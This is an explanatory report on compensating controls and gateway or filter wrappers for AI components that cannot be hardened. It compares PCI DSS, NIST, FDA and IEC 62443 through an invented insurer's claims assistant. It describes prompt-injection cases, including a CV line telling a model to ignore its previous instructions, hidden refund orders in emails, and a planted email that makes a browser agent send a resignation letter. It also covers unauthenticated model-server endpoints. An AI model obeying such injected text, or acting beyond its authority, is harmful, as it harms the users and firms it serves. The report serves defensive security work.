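# Compensating controls and wrapper layers for AI components that cannot be fully hardened

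## Compensating controls and the AI components that need them

A compensating control is a security measure that an operator uses in place of a required one that the system cannot support. NIST, the US standards institute, specifies that the substitute must provide "equivalent or comparable protection". The practice is older than AI. For example, if a scanner's software does not support passwords, a hospital can lock the room and record who takes the key. This keeps strangers away from the scanner without changing its software.

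AI systems run into this problem often. Their parts include language models, the server programs that run them, and agents (language models that can call tools, for instance to send an email, query a database or move money). Some of these parts fail a security requirement, and nobody can or will repair them from the inside, so operators build something around them. Seven terms come up again and again:

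| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Security requirement | A stated property or function that a system or component must have | The server must identify every user |
| Control | A technical or organisational measure that meets a requirement or reduces a risk | A login page |
| Hardening | Changing a component itself so that it resists attack | Installing a patch that closes a hole in the server |
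| Compensating control | A control that replaces a required one nobody can implement, and that should protect about as well | A firewall rule that lets only one trusted machine reach a server without passwords |
| Wrapper | Any layer outside a component that its inputs, outputs or actions pass through and that can inspect, change or block them | A program that checks each answer before the user sees it |
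| Gateway | A wrapper on the network path that handles identity, access, quotas and logging | A proxy that demands a key and then forwards the request |
| Filter | A wrapper that judges content, usually with a trained classifier, and blocks or alters what it judges harmful | A classifier that holds back emails resembling known attacks |

A wrapper counts as a compensating control only when it replaces a specific requirement. A filter that keeps a chatbot polite, for example, may not replace any. Security standards set formal conditions for such replacements.

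Three quite different situations leave an operator with a component that it cannot harden.

### No one maintains it

The maintainers of TorchServe, a program for serving models built with the PyTorch framework, have stopped work on it. The software has a sensible security default, requiring an access token, but the maintainers plan no updates, bug fixes or security patches and warn that vulnerabilities may stay open. Hugging Face's *Text Generation Inference*, a toolkit for the same job, is a milder case. The company still accepts small fixes but recommends other engines from now on.

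Both of these are server programs. Patching a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, is different because it usually means more training. The operator of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, could in principle do that training itself, but it would need data, hardware and people able to check that the new version still does its old job. A firm that chose a free model to save money may well have none of these. So a model is often "legacy" as much because its operator lacks the means to update it as because of the model itself. The obvious solution is to replace the model, and a compensating control is a stopgap until then.

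### It never had the function

Ollama, an open-source program for running language models on one's own machine, has a local interface that requires no authentication. This is reasonable by default, when the program accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. *Silent Brothers*, a study by security researchers at SentinelLABS and the scanning firm Censys, counted 175,108 Ollama hosts reachable from the internet in 130 countries over 293 days. More than 48% advertised the ability to call tools. The total overstates the steady exposure, since 36% of the hosts appeared only once and about 23,000 produced most of the activity. SentinelLABS reports that the persistent hosts often lack authentication, but doesn't give a percentage.

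Gaps are easier to overlook when a component has some protection. The model server vLLM accepts an access key, but according to vLLM's *Security* page, the key guards only addresses under certain path prefixes. Anyone who can reach the server can use the unguarded address `/invocations` to run the same model without a key, `/pause` to stop it, or `/update_weights` to alter it. The maintainers recommend putting a reverse proxy in front of the server to act as a gateway. The proxy should receive all outside requests first, pass on only those for addresses the operator has listed, and add its own authentication, rate limits and logging.

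Some of these gaps are deliberate. The PyTorch component that vLLM uses for traffic between machines omits authorisation for speed, and its developers intend it only for private networks. The code is open, so an operator could add authorisation, but most will find it easier to use a proxy, which will also keep working after the next upgrade.

### No known method gives the property

Funding and maintainers cannot harden a component when nobody knows how to build in the required property. The main example is resistance to prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that a language model treats as an instruction.

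Older technologies eliminated a similar weakness. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) gives the example of the telephone network, where callers could no longer control the system by whistling into the phone once commands and voices travelled on separate channels. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that language models have no equivalent fix.

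His argument starts from SQL, the language in which programs query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a form field, the website inserts that text into its own query, and the database runs the result. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the query and the user's text separately, so the database engine never interprets the text as a command. This works because the engine distinguishes instructions, which it carries out, from data, which it stores or uses in a query.

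A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It receives the operator's instructions and a stranger's text as one sequence of tokens (word fragments) and predicts the next token from all of them. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may do so. Developers can try to detect such lines, mark the CV as data, or train the model to rank the recruiter's words above the candidate's. David C argues that all three methods try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

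He therefore prefers to compare prompt injection to the confused deputy problem, in which someone without certain privileges tricks a component that has them into acting on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable" and prompt injection a residual risk that no product or appliance removes. Designers should limit what the system can do with deterministic controls, which apply fixed rules and don't rely on a model's judgement. If the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

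Current models enforce no boundary between instruction and data because of how engineers build them. The claim that they never will is less certain, and David C mostly hedges this forecast ("a good chance"). Next-token prediction does not establish it by itself, since a predictor can learn to treat marked text differently, and training already achieves some of this. But training has not supplied the guarantee that a parameterised query gives, which holds for every input, including those an attacker has yet to write.

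### Replies since December 2025

Two weeks later OpenAI, the developer with perhaps the most reason to disagree, largely agreed. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company defends its browser agent. OpenAI used reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) to train a language model to write injections. This attacker model could test each draft on a simulated victim, read the victim's reasoning, and revise. In one attack it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI then trained the agent against such attacks and released the new version.

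This is full hardening, and it probably helps, though OpenAI published no before-and-after success rates with it. The company still judged prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The method also needs a vendor with access to the model, a large computing budget and a reason to continue the work, all of which an abandoned model lacks.

A more formal answer came in June 2026 from three independent researchers, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. Suppose an observer sees one of the vectors inside a model and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, each being equally likely. The best possible guesser errs with probability

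$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of vectors lie: 0 if they coincide, 1 if they never overlap. A distance of 0.9 leaves an error of 5%, and only complete separation brings it to zero. At the model's input the distributions certainly overlap, because the word "the" gets the same vector whoever wrote it. From this and two further steps Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee what they call Semantic-Faithful Control. Under that property, decisions such as refusals and tool calls may depend on what untrusted text means but never on how its author encoded it.

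The proof is weaker than it first looks. The paper acknowledges that it only assumes the overlap deeper in the network, where context has already changed the vectors. Designers of defences hope to show that training can separate the two kinds of text at that depth. An error above zero could also still be very small. The property also fits the worry poorly, because a model that obeyed every injected order, in any encoding, would satisfy it. The theorem is still useful for identifying where a guarantee could come from, because it exempts models with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, models whose attention mechanism structurally blocks untrusted text from steering decisions, and systems in which a policy engine outside the model authorises each tool call.

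Researchers are working on the first two. According to *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026), *StruQ* puts instructions and data into separate channels and relies on a model trained to follow only the instruction channel. This requires retraining the model and changing its interface, which is hard when someone else owns the weights. The title of *Heads of Security* (October 2026) claims that learned attention gates improve robustness, which is a more modest claim than separating instructions from data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) still lists typed prompt regions and attention that tracks provenance as research directions, and finds that delimiters and role labels create no hard boundary.

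*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) gives a proof that prompt-rewriting wrappers cannot eliminate all unsafe outputs if they rewrite similar prompts in similar ways and leave safe prompts unchanged. The proof does not cover filters that simply reject some inputs.

Ten months later, David C's claim about guarantees still holds for the models that operators run, and his forecast about future models remains unresolved. The NCSC still recommends controls that sit outside the model. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in August 2026 that it was urging sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls for autonomous agents.

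### An insurer's claims assistant

An invented case brings the three situations together. An insurer has an assistant that handles small claims. It runs on an open-weight model whose developer has moved on and will issue no new version. The model sits on a server program without logins, which answers any machine that can reach it and keeps no usable record of who asked what. The assistant reads customers' emails, looks up their files, and can issue refunds through a payment tool. The insurer's security policy sets four requirements:

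- R1: identify every caller.
- R2: log every call.
- R3: keep one customer's data from anyone else.
- R4: let no outside text cause a refund.

The assistant meets none of these natively, that is, without outside help. R1 and R2 fail because the server lacks the necessary functions. R3 fails because the model does not separate data by customer. If two customers' files end up in the same prompt, nothing inside the model keeps the first customer's address out of a reply to the second.

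R4 runs into the problem David C described. The Record reported at the time on an earlier NCSC warning about a similar case, involving a bank's assistant and an attacker who sends the account holder a transaction request. Against the insurer, an attacker would need only one email with a line of white text ordering a refund.

R4 also requires more than resistance to prompt injection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes separating instructions from data as an open problem and notes that it may not be attainable. It adds that even perfect separation would probably not be enough, because hostile data can corrupt the arguments an agent passes to its tools. For example, a customer might write that a £90 repair cost £900. That text contains no instruction, but the assistant may still copy the figure into the payment tool, and the outside text would then cause a refund that the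 insurer did not owe.

The insurer cannot patch the server or retrain the model this year, and it does not want to switch the assistant off, so it can only add controls around the assistant. Which of the four requirements can a layer outside the model substitute for?

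## The conditions a substitute control must meet

Several bodies have written conditions for substitute controls, and the most detailed come from the payment card industry. Card brands and banks require shops and payment firms that handle card numbers to follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024). Its Appendix B allows a compensating control where a firm cannot meet a requirement as written, and sets six criteria the control must meet.

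The insurer's four requirements come from its own policy. PCI DSS would apply to the assistant only if the assistant handled card data or could affect its security. The PCI DSS criteria are still worth borrowing because they are specific enough for a control to fail them.

Before any of the six applies, the firm needs a "legitimate and documented" technical or business constraint. Lauren Holloway, director of data security standards at the PCI Security Standards Council, says the common case is a legacy system that the firm cannot update. The insurer's server without logins seems to fit, but the insurer could probably move the model to another server program within months. It would therefore have to document what prevents the move, such as claims software that works only with the present server. Appendix B doesn't mention cost. Cost could well count as a business constraint, but a firm that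 writes only "a new server is expensive" should expect an argument with its assessor, the person who checks its compliance.

### Intent and rigour

A compensating control must first meet the "intent and rigor" of the original requirement, meaning the reason for it and how strictly it applies. A firm under PCI DSS can look up the reason, because the Council prints an objective with most requirements and a purpose in the accompanying guidance. The insurer has four short sentences and would first have to write down the purpose of each.

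R1 requires identifying every caller. Suppose the insurer installs a gateway and gives the whole claims department one shared key. That key is enough if R1 exists only to keep strangers out, but not if R1 exists so that an investigator can trace a wrongly paid refund to a person, because forty people hold the key.

A control can serve the right purpose without being rigorous enough. Suppose each employee now has a personal key, but a nightly batch job still connects straight to the server because nobody wanted to rewrite it. The gateway is then not rigorous enough, because R1 covers every caller, including the batch job.

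### A similar level of defence

The substitute must also provide a similar level of defence, enough to offset the risk behind the original requirement. It doesn't have to be perfect, because a login page on the server would also have failed occasionally, when people gave their passwords to phishing sites. The gateway has to be about as good as the login page that the server lacks, and it could easily be better if it also requires a code from the employee's phone.

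The insurer cannot make this comparison for R4, which lets no outside text cause a refund. No current model resists prompt injection reliably, so there is no native control to measure against. The Council's wording ties the level of defence to the risk that the requirement was designed to counter, so the insurer cannot call its filter similar to the best-trained models on the market just because both stop most attacks. If a filter stops 98 of every 100 hostile emails, the other two still cause refunds, and the attacker can send another hundred the next day.

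So the insurer must either use a control that works without recognising the attack or openly weaken R4, for example to a maximum loss per month. Weakening R4 is legitimate, but the insurer should record it as a change to the requirement, not as a compensating control.

### Above and beyond

A firm gets no credit for measures it had to take anyway. Appendix B requires in a separate criterion that the control be "above and beyond" the other requirements, and another criterion explains what counts as beyond.

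An existing requirement can't count as a compensating control if it already applies to the item under review. For example, PCI DSS requires firms to encrypt the passwords that administrators send across a network. A firm that cannot encrypt them might point to its complex passwords and its lockout after repeated wrong guesses. The PCI Security Standards Council rejects both measures because they are already required for passwords and don't reduce the risk of interception. An eavesdropper who captures an unencrypted password can log in without guessing, however complex the password is.

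The objection about interception is stronger. A firm could answer the other objection by making its passwords twice as long as the standard requires, but longer passwords would not stop an eavesdropper. An extra measure is therefore not enough unless it addresses the same risk as the control it replaces.

The insurer could make the same mistake with R3, which keeps one customer's data from anyone else. Suppose it cites its encryption of stored customer files as the compensating control, but its policy already requires that encryption. Even stronger encryption would not protect a file once it is in a prompt, because the claims system has to decrypt the file before the model can read it.

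An existing requirement may count as a substitute control if it applies to another area but not to the item under review. Suppose the insurer's policy requires a second employee to approve every payment from the accounts department but doesn't cover the assistant's refunds. Extending the approval step to those refunds would go beyond what the policy requires of the assistant. It would also address the right risk, provided the employee reads the actual claim. An employee who reads only the assistant's summary may approve whatever the hostile email put there.

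Finally, a firm may combine existing requirements with new controls. The Council's example is a security hole that an attacker can exploit through a network interface, where the vendor has not yet issued a patch. A compensating control could then consist of all three of these measures:

- Segmentation: the firm divides its internal network into zones and controls the traffic between them.
- Address filtering: only the devices that need the interface can reach it.
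- Monitoring: an intrusion detection or prevention system inspects all traffic to the interface.

Each measure closes a gap that the others leave. Segmentation puts most of the firm's machines in a different zone from the weak interface. Filtering allows only a short list of the remaining machines to connect to it. Monitoring covers the machines on that list, since an attacker may have taken one of them over.

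This is the closest example in Appendix B to an AI operator's position, and its controls suit the insurer's server quite well. But the Council assumes the patch is only late, while the insurer's server will never get one, so its unpatched vulnerabilities will accumulate. Segmentation and filtering remain effective because they work the same way whichever vulnerability the attacker has found. Monitoring is likely to lose more of its effectiveness, to the extent that its rules describe attacks already seen.

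The recipe does nothing for R4, because the hostile email enters through the claims system, which must be on the list of permitted machines for the assistant to work. On the network, the email is an ordinary request from a trusted address.

### The added risk

The control must also "address the additional risk imposed by not adhering to" the requirement. This condition overlaps with the level of defence, but it focuses on the gap that remains behind the substitute. The insurer's gateway does not change the server behind it, so a technician logged in to the server's own machine, or malware running there, can still call the model directly without leaving an identity or a log entry. The insurer would have to limit who can use that machine and configure it to accept outside connections only from the gateway.

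Logging has a similar remaining weakness. Once all requests come through the gateway, any trace on the server shows the gateway as the caller, so the gateway's log is the only evidence of who asked what. If an intruder or a careless administrator deletes the log, that evidence is lost. The insurer should therefore copy it to a machine that the gateway's administrators cannot alter.

### Now and later, but not before

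A compensating control must meet the requirement now and in the future, and it cannot make up for work missed in the past. The Council gives the example of a task that a firm should have performed two quarters ago but didn't. Holloway explains that version 4.0 of the standard added this rule as a clarification, and that the Council had never meant compensating controls to excuse missed work.

The insurer has this problem with R2, the requirement to log every call. A gateway installed today cannot supply last quarter's missing logs. The insurer can reconstruct some of that period from emails and payment records, which may help an investigator, but R2 remains unmet for that quarter and the insurer should report it as unmet.

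The assessor must re-examine every compensating control against all the criteria at each annual assessment, and the firm needs processes that keep the control working in between, because an AI system can change a lot in a year. For example, if the insurer's developers give the assistant a second tool that changes customers' bank details, the approval step for refunds will still work as before, but it will no longer cover the risk, because an attacker could redirect a genuine refund to another account.

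Controls also break. The Council has an additional requirement, covering only some firms, for prompt detection, alerts and repair when a critical security control fails. Its guidance gives the example of a firewall that erases all its rules. An ordinary firm whose firewall failed this way might still have passwords on the systems behind it. The insurer has no other control behind its gateway, so if the gateway fails and lets traffic through, the server is as exposed as it was before the gateway was added.

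The Council also warns that a compensating control that works in one environment will not work in all of them, because its effect depends on the configuration and on the controls around it. A vendor's claim that its gateway is a compensating control therefore means little until somebody has checked where the gateway sits and what can bypass it.

### Cannot comply, or would rather not

PCI DSS allows a compensating control when a firm cannot follow a requirement. It also offers a customized approach, in which a firm that could follow the requirement chooses to meet its stated objective with a control of its own design. The PCI Security Standards Council issued guidance on the two options in 2026 because firms and assessors kept confusing them.

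A firm that prefers a customized control takes on more work. It has to analyse the risk of each such control, test it, document the methods and results, and keep collecting evidence that it works. The assessor then has to devise separate tests, because the standard's ready-made tests fit only the standard method. The Council recommends this route only to organisations with mature risk management, including dedicated risk-management staff. Firms cannot use it for some requirements.

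A compensating control requires a worksheet with six headings. Filling it in honestly takes considerable work, but less than the alternative, which gives firms a motive to describe a preference as a constraint. The difference between the two is not always clear. The insurer, for example, cannot add logins to its server this year, but it could buy a different server next year, and at some point continuing to use the old one becomes a choice.

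A firm may use both options for one requirement, as long as they cover different parts of its systems. In Holloway's example, a firm meets a malware protection requirement with a compensating control on one type of server that has a real constraint, a customized control on other components, and the standard method on the rest. The insurer could do the same for R1 by putting a gateway in front of the old server and using a novel identity scheme on its newer ones.

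A firm may not use a compensating control within the customized approach. Holloway reasons that the firm designed its own control to meet the objective, so if that control falls short, the firm should fix the design instead of adding a compensating control.

Under the guidance, assessors also cannot assess a control they helped design or install. This matters more for AI than for firewalls because few people understand AI systems well, and an insurer may be tempted to have the same consultant build the wrapper and then approve it. If the documentation is incomplete, the assessor may be unable to confirm that even a good control works.

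### NIST's four steps

US federal agencies begin from a baseline, a ready-made set of controls for systems of low, moderate or high impact, and then adapt it to their own circumstances. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) gives the rules for this adaptation, which NIST calls tailoring. An agency that has to drop a control, but still needs the protection, can use a compensating control in four steps:

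1. Choose the substitute from NIST's own catalogue of security and privacy controls.
2. Explain how it satisfies the requirement and why the agency could not implement the original.
3. Turn to other sources if the catalogue has nothing suitable.
4. Assess and accept the risks that come with the substitute.

The insurer could find controls for R1 and R2 in the catalogue, which has whole families for identification and for audit records. For R4, it might well need other sources. NIST's last step addresses the risk that the substitute itself introduces, which Appendix B leaves out. The insurer's gateway would hold every employee's key and a log of customers' private information. That would make it a better target for a thief than the server was, and somebody has to accept this risk knowingly.

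NIST accepts a wider range of reasons for using a compensating control than the Council does. An agency may use one when the original control is technically infeasible, would harm the agency's work, or is "not cost effective".

NIST's examples also apply a loose standard of comparability. A small organisation may not have enough staff for separation of duties, which prevents any one employee from both ordering and approving a payment. NIST suggests more frequent audits, training for the role, or stricter screening of staff instead. These measures are sensible, but they do a different job. An audit, for example, finds a fraudulent payment that separation of duties would have stopped. If an insurer audited the assistant's refunds every Friday, it could estimate that week's losses but would still not meet R4.

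Other remarks in the document are stricter. NIST states that organisations do not use compensating controls to avoid complying with requirements, and that one original control may need more than one substitute. Where the obstacle is technological, the substitute may last only until the agency updates the system. Agencies may not drop controls that a law, regulation or federal policy requires, so they cannot use cost to justify replacing them with compensating controls. If the insurer followed the same rule and R3 reflected data protection law, it could not use the expense of keeping customers' files apart to justify a substitute.

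For every control it drops, the agency records its rationale in the system's security and privacy plans, and the responsible officials approve the rationale along with the plans. Those officials belong to the organisation itself. This is the largest practical difference from the card industry, where the firm has to convince an assessor who took no part in designing the control.

### Medical devices

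The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adapted NIST's definition of a compensating control to equipment that one company builds and another uses. *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), the FDA's nonbinding guidance, defines it as a control external to the device's design, used in place of controls that the manufacturer did not design in. The user, such as a hospital, puts it in place and can configure it on site. The guidance covers devices already in use, which the FDA calls legacy devices.

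In the FDA's example, a manufacturer finds that an intruder on the hospital's network could probably disrupt a device's safety or essential performance. The manufacturer then establishes that the device works safely and effectively without the network, and instructs hospitals to configure their networks to block unauthorised access to the device.

(The IEC 62443 standards for industrial control systems have a close relative, the compensating countermeasure.)

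The FDA's threshold is lower than the other two in one respect, since a control qualifies if it gives "supplementary or comparable" protection, and a supplementary measure could fall well short of the missing one. But the guidance separately requires the remaining risk of patient harm to be acceptably low. That is arguably a better test than equivalence, because a hospital cares more about whether anyone can still tamper with the infusion pump than about whether a locked-down network resembles a password.

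The claims assistant differs from the example in two ways. The device's manufacturer knows the device, does the analysis and tells the hospital what to do, but the developer of the insurer's model no longer works on it, and nobody else does this for the insurer. The device could also work without the connection that endangered it, whereas the assistant's only purpose is to handle customers' emails, which are also an attacker's route to it.

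| | PCI DSS, Appendix B | NIST, tailoring rules | FDA, definition and example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted reasons | A legitimate, documented technical or business constraint; no mention of cost | Technical infeasibility, harm to the organisation's work, or poor cost-effectiveness, so cost counts | The manufacturer did not design the control in; no mention of cost |
| Who judges equivalence | An assessor with no part in designing the control | The organisation's own responsible officials | The manufacturer, who then instructs the user |
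| Documentation | A worksheet and an entry in the compliance report | A rationale in the system's security and privacy plans | None in the definition |
| Review or expiry | Review every year; no expiry date | Sometimes only until the system's next update; no fixed date | None in the definition |

No column contains an expiry date, so a stopgap that passes its review each year can stay for as long as the firm likes. PCI DSS limits this slightly through another additional requirement that applies only to some firms. They must review their hardware and software at least once every 12 months and plan a remedy, up to replacement, for anything that no longer meets their requirements, but the plan has no deadline either.

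### When an authority demands replacement

Governments sometimes stop accepting temporary fixes. On 5 February 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of US civilian agencies, issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02 on edge devices that their manufacturers no longer support. Edge devices are the firewalls, routers, load balancers and similar equipment at the boundary of a network.

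The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Shifts Federal Cyber Security Landscape With Sweeping Mandate* sets out the timetable. Agencies had to update outdated software immediately if a supported version existed. They had three months, until May 2026, to report which of their devices are on a list CISA maintains. By February 2027 they must remove every listed device whose support has ended by then, and by August 2027 every other unsupported edge device they have identified. By February 2028 they need a process for finding edge devices and removing them before their support ends.

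The directive lets an agency put off an update that would disrupt a mission-critical function. It also exempts operational technology (the systems that run physical equipment) and cloud services that agencies buy through the government's FedRAMP programme. But the Center mentions no mission-critical exception to the order to remove devices. Neither the Center nor The Hacker News' *CISA Orders Removal of Unsupported Edge Devices to Reduce Federal Network Risk* (2026), which goes through the same steps, lists a compensating control as an alternative.

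CISA recognises that this takes time and money. Its cybersecurity chief, Nick Andersen, said in Federal News Network's *CISA tells agencies to identify, upgrade unsupported edge devices* (2026) that the 12-month step lets agencies complete their inventories and spread purchases over more than one budget year. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* (2026), CISA doesn't fine agencies that miss a deadline, but it and the White House budget office track them.

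A substitute control is not good enough for a device that no longer receives support. CISA, FBI and NCSC's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) warns that state-backed attackers use these devices to reach the modern systems behind them, and that the risks become harder and costlier to manage as the devices age. Federal News Network quotes the NCSC's guidance that once support ends, "there are limits on the measures that will be effective" against new threats. This applies to a model server as much as to a router. Where an agency cannot replace a device immediately, the fact sheet advises running the latest available software, but that update addresses only vulnerabilities found before its release.

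A control's position in the network also matters. Operators use edge devices such as firewalls to compensate for weaknesses elsewhere, such as an old database. An old firewall faces the internet with nothing in front of it, and when it goes out of support, everything that relied on it loses its substitute control too. The insurer's gateway therefore has to be something that a vendor or a capable team still maintains.

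CISA had gone further in an earlier emergency. Its *ED 25-03 Identify and Mitigate Potential Compromise of Cisco Devices* responded to an active attack campaign against Cisco firewalls and to two flaws, one of which lets an attacker run code on the device remotely. CISA judged the risk unacceptable and told agencies to disconnect unsupported models and upgrade the devices they meant to keep.

Neither order binds a private insurer, and a model server is not an edge device. Help Net Security quotes CISA's view that unsupported devices "should not reside anywhere on federal networks", which goes well beyond the directive's scope. If the insurer adopted that view and replaced its server with a maintained one that had logins and proper records, the new server would itself satisfy R1 and R2. Replacing the model would do far less for R4, because the new model would also be open to prompt injection.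 For R4, the closest equivalent to decommissioning is to remove the assistant's access to the refund tool.

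## Which requirements can be met outside an AI component

Industrial engineers have long worked with components that cannot be fully hardened. The controller that opens a valve in a chemical plant often cannot run a virus scanner or store a list of users, and the plant cannot easily stop production to replace it. Under the IEC 62443 series of industrial security standards, a component must meet some requirements itself but may rely on the surrounding system for others.

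The series doesn't apply to the insurer or its model server. Its method works fairly well for AI components, but not all of its answers do.

### Capability and target levels

Part 4-2 of the series lists the requirements for a single component under seven headings, including identification of users, control over what they may do, integrity and confidentiality. A component gets a separate rating from 0 to 4 under each heading, and 0 means that it meets no requirements there. CENELEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026), a draft amendment to Part 4-2 from the European standards body for electrical technology, describes each level by the misuse it should make less likely. The last column gives the draft's main demands for logins:

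| Level | Misuse | Logins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental | Any login for people, including a shared account |
| 2 | Simple means, few resources, generic skills, low motivation | A unique login for each person; programs and devices must also identify themselves |
| 3 | Sophisticated means, moderate resources, knowledge of industrial systems | Multifactor login for people; a unique identity for each program and device |
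| 4 | Sophisticated means, extended resources, high motivation | As level 3, with lifetime limits on the passwords that programs use |

A component's capability level is the security level it reaches on its own. Its target level is the one required by its zone, a group of equipment that the owner protects to the same standard. In *Terminology in IEC 62443*, Huehn explains how a measure outside the component can make up the difference between the two levels. The series' term for this is a compensating countermeasure. It addresses the remaining risk, so a weaker component can stay in a stricter zone.

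Suppose the insurer treated its claims department as a zone and set a target level of 2 for identification. The server has no logins, so its capability level for identification is 0, and the gateway has to make up the difference. One shared key would reach only level 1. Personal keys would reach level 2 only if the gateway could also identify the nightly batch job.

### Does outside help improve the component's own rating?

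The zone meets its target with the gateway in place, but it is less clear whether the server is now a level 2 component or still a level 0 component with a good gateway.

Huehn, who develops safety-related products, compared the wording of the parts and found two answers on whether countermeasures count. Parts 2 and 3 of the series define the capability level as what a component can do without countermeasures, or "natively", so the server stays at 0. The 2019 edition of Part 4-2 seems to let countermeasures count, because it provides for requirements that a component can meet only with outside help. IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025), the guide for evaluating components against Part 4-2, labels a requirement that passes as either "met by component" or "met by system integration".

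Huehn tried to reconcile these passages and concluded that they can't be reconciled. He works from the text alone, without inside knowledge of the committee's intent, so its members may see no contradiction.

A level 2 rating that depends on a gateway is misleading if the buyer installs the server without one. But there is also a good reason to count controls outside the component. The operator of a plant with two hundred controllers wants them all to consult one central directory rather than keep two hundred separate lists of users. A rating of 0 would make such a controller look no better than one that lets anybody in.

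IEC protects the buyer mainly through documentation. An evaluator can accept a countermeasure if the supplier can describe how to use it to meet the requirement. For each requirement it leaves to the system, the supplier must provide security guidelines for integration and maintenance, and document the protections it expects in the customer's environment. A supplier that doesn't know where its component will be used must either build in every capability or document its assumptions about the surrounding system.

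All of this assumes a supplier who can write such guidelines, and the insurer's server has none if its maintainers have left. The evaluation method also assumes that the supplier followed the secure development process in Part 4-1, and IEC puts components developed in other ways outside the method's focus. The insurer could write the missing documents itself. They would help whoever maintains the gateway after its builders leave, but the server still wouldn't get a rating.

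### The European draft of February 2026

CENELEC's draft renames the clause on compensating countermeasures "Supporting measures". IEC defines a compensating countermeasure as an action taken "in lieu of or in addition to" a component's own capabilities. The draft defines a supporting measure as a function or procedure in the component's surroundings that supports the implementation of a requirement. This definition no longer includes replacing the component's own capabilities, although the draft keeps the old term in its glossary. Huehn welcomes the new name because it separates two concepts that he considers similar in spirit but different in practice.

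For logins, the draft also answers the question about ratings. A component passes at level 2 if it uniquely identifies its users "either directly or by supporting measures", so outside help does count. The wording for other requirements is less generous:

| Requirement | Who meets it in the draft | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticate people | Component or supporting measure | The measure can be a central directory, or a local component acting on the first one's behalf |
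| Authenticate programs and devices | Component or supporting measure | Applies from level 2 |
| Enforce what each user may do | Component | Outside help may define which role has which permissions |
| Produce audit records | Component | Most of the storage may be elsewhere |
| Detect and prevent malicious code | Component or supporting measure | For example, a firewall that checks the content of packets |
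| Validate input | Component | Applies from level 1 |
| Withstand floods of messages | Component | Applies from level 2 |

Whether a substitute is good enough can depend on how a user reaches the component. The draft requires a component with a local screen or keypad to be able to warn people, before they log in, that the owner monitors its use. If the component cannot display the warning, a printed notice next to the keypad is enough for people who log in there, but not for those who connect over the network.

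The insurer's gateway fits the row on authenticating people well, since it acts on the server's behalf. It fits the row on permissions less clearly. A controller that consults a directory gets the user's identity and then applies the permissions itself, but a server behind a gateway receives no information about the user and carries out every request that reaches it. The server therefore fails the permissions requirement as worded. However, the clause on supporting measures applies to the whole document and allows such measures for any requirement that a component cannot meet alone, provided that the component's documentation describes them. Two evaluators could therefore reasonably disagree about whether this server complies.

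The requirement to validate input comes closest to the insurer's problem with R4, the rule that no outside text may cause a refund. The requirement is meant to prevent misinterpretation, and the draft's first example, "unintentionally interpreting data as instructions", is a fair description of prompt injection, although the draft never mentions language models. The requirement covers only input that can affect the component's security, so it might not apply to a model that can only summarise maintenance reports. It would apply to a model that reads those reports and can change a pump's settings, and that model would probably fail at level 1.

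The draft contains no general test of equivalence like those of the card industry and NIST. It doesn't need one for logins, because the same acceptance criterion applies whether the component or a gateway handles them. At level 2, a gateway has to identify each user uniquely, just as a built-in login would. Applying the same criterion is simpler and stricter than asking whether two different protections are comparable.

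### The Cyber Resilience Act

The draft exists because of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation that sets essential cybersecurity requirements for "products with digital elements", a category that covers most hardware and software on the EU market. The European Commission asked for standards to give manufacturers one voluntary way to comply. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the amended Part 4-2, a supplier that follows the relevant clauses gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume its product meets the corresponding requirements.

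An annex matches the draft's clauses to the Act's requirements. The requirement to protect against unauthorised access corresponds to a long list of clauses, including those on logins. A supplier could therefore leave authentication to its customer's directory and still earn the presumption for that requirement, as long as it met the other clauses on the list.

It could not do the same for known vulnerabilities. For those, the annex refers to the secure development process of Part 4-1, which requires the supplier to support the component as well as develop it. A separate clause requires the component to be able to install every update the supplier makes available. Abandoned software meets this requirement because it has no updates to install, but it fails the support requirement, and adding a gateway does not change that.

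In February 2026 the draft was at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on it. Its wording on supporting measures could still change. CENELEC proposed that countries adopt the final version within 12 months of its becoming available and withdraw conflicting standards within 36. The presumption of conformity depends on citation in the Official Journal, so suppliers cannot yet rely on the draft. CENELEC warns that the presumption lasts only as long as the citation does, and advises users to check the Journal's list frequently.

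### Sorting the requirements of an AI component

The same exercise works for AI. The table assumes complete mediation, which means that every access to the component passes through the control. It also relies on the principle that a wrapper can act only on what passes through it.

| Requirement | Can a layer outside the component meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identify every caller | Fully | The gateway checks the caller before the request reaches the component |
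| Log every call | Fully | Every request and every answer crosses the gateway |
| Enforce quotas | Fully | The gateway counts usage and refuses the excess |
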